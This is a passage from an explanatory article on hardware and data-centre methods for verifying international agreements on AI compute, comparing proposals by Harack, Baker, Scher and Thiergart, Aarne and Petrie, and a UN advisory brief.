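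Separate devices therefore seem the better starting point for limits on very large computing projects, where an error of a few percent may be tolerable. They are less suitable for an agreement that depends on knowing exactly which program ran. Such an agreement would probably require features inside the chip or a way to check the work afterwards.

### Data centres that both sides trust

One way to check the work afterwards is to repeat some of it on other computers. The host's data centre first records a hash, or fingerprint, of each program and its data. Inspectors later choose a few of these records at random. The host encrypts those programs and their data and sends them to a data centre that both sides trust. That centre confirms that they match the fingerprints, runs the agreed tests and releases only the results. The fingerprints prevent the host from substituting a harmless program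 after it learns which records the inspectors have chosen.

Harack and colleagues propose that the states build and secure this centre together. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which the two sides divide control. The inspecting state supplies and operates the computers so that it can trust their results. The host controls the outer room, blocks unauthorised signals and searches people as they leave, so that its secrets stay inside. This arrangement may suit rivals better than a jointly designed chip because neither side has to examine every circuit in the other's hardware.

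The scheme still depends on accurate fingerprints. If the host's accelerators or monitoring devices recorded only permitted work and left out prohibited work, the trusted centre would find the record correct even though it was incomplete. Harack and colleagues would produce the fingerprints with security features already in some accelerators or with new network hardware, so the other state would still have to trust a device in the host's data centre.

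In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". They found that most of the technical methods they reviewed needed years of development, but they argue that greater access can often replace missing technology in the meantime. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras now if the host let them in.

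The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief, also lists jointly built data centres and added monitoring devices among the options. It reports that experts disagreed widely about building verification into chips. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

### Who would design, make and check the hardware

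The proposals differ most in how much they expect rivals to build together.

| Proposal | Who designs the hardware | Who makes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie | An open project, a joint team or each bloc separately | Factories under international oversight | Independent test centres and member states |
| Baker and colleagues | Perhaps both sides together, using one simple open design | Factories that the host can watch and the inspectors trust | Both sides, by scanning devices and taking random ones apart |
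| Harack and colleagues | Teams from rival states, or an open project | For separate devices, possibly older factories with both sides taking part | Both sides, through inspection and then continuous monitoring |
| Scher and Thiergart | Existing chipmakers at first | Factories that the states monitor | Visiting inspectors, helped by cameras |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board | Left open | Suppliers with stronger security | Auditors from several countries |

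All five proposals would let more than one state check the hardware, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because many of the same people contributed to them. Aarne and Scher, for example, both worked on the Oxford report. Baker, Harack, Scher and two of the flexHEG researchers helped with the UN brief, as reviewers or participants in an expert discussion. The research reports also list no authors affiliated with Chinese institutions, and Chinese engineers might well object to different parts of the designs.

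Baker and colleagues mention a first trial of some of the technology, in which the UK's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined used existing chip security features to run confidential tests. The participants were cooperating, so the trial did not test whether the features would withstand an owner determined to defeat them.

Harack and colleagues note that a 2024 meeting in Venice drew attention to the need for AI verification. Its participants included Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada. It is unclear whether American and Chinese engineers have since examined a prototype together. They could begin with a power sensor, which would reveal little about either country's accelerators. Each side could build ten sensors to a shared design, hide a change among them, and let the other side take apart some chosen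 at random to see whether it finds the change.
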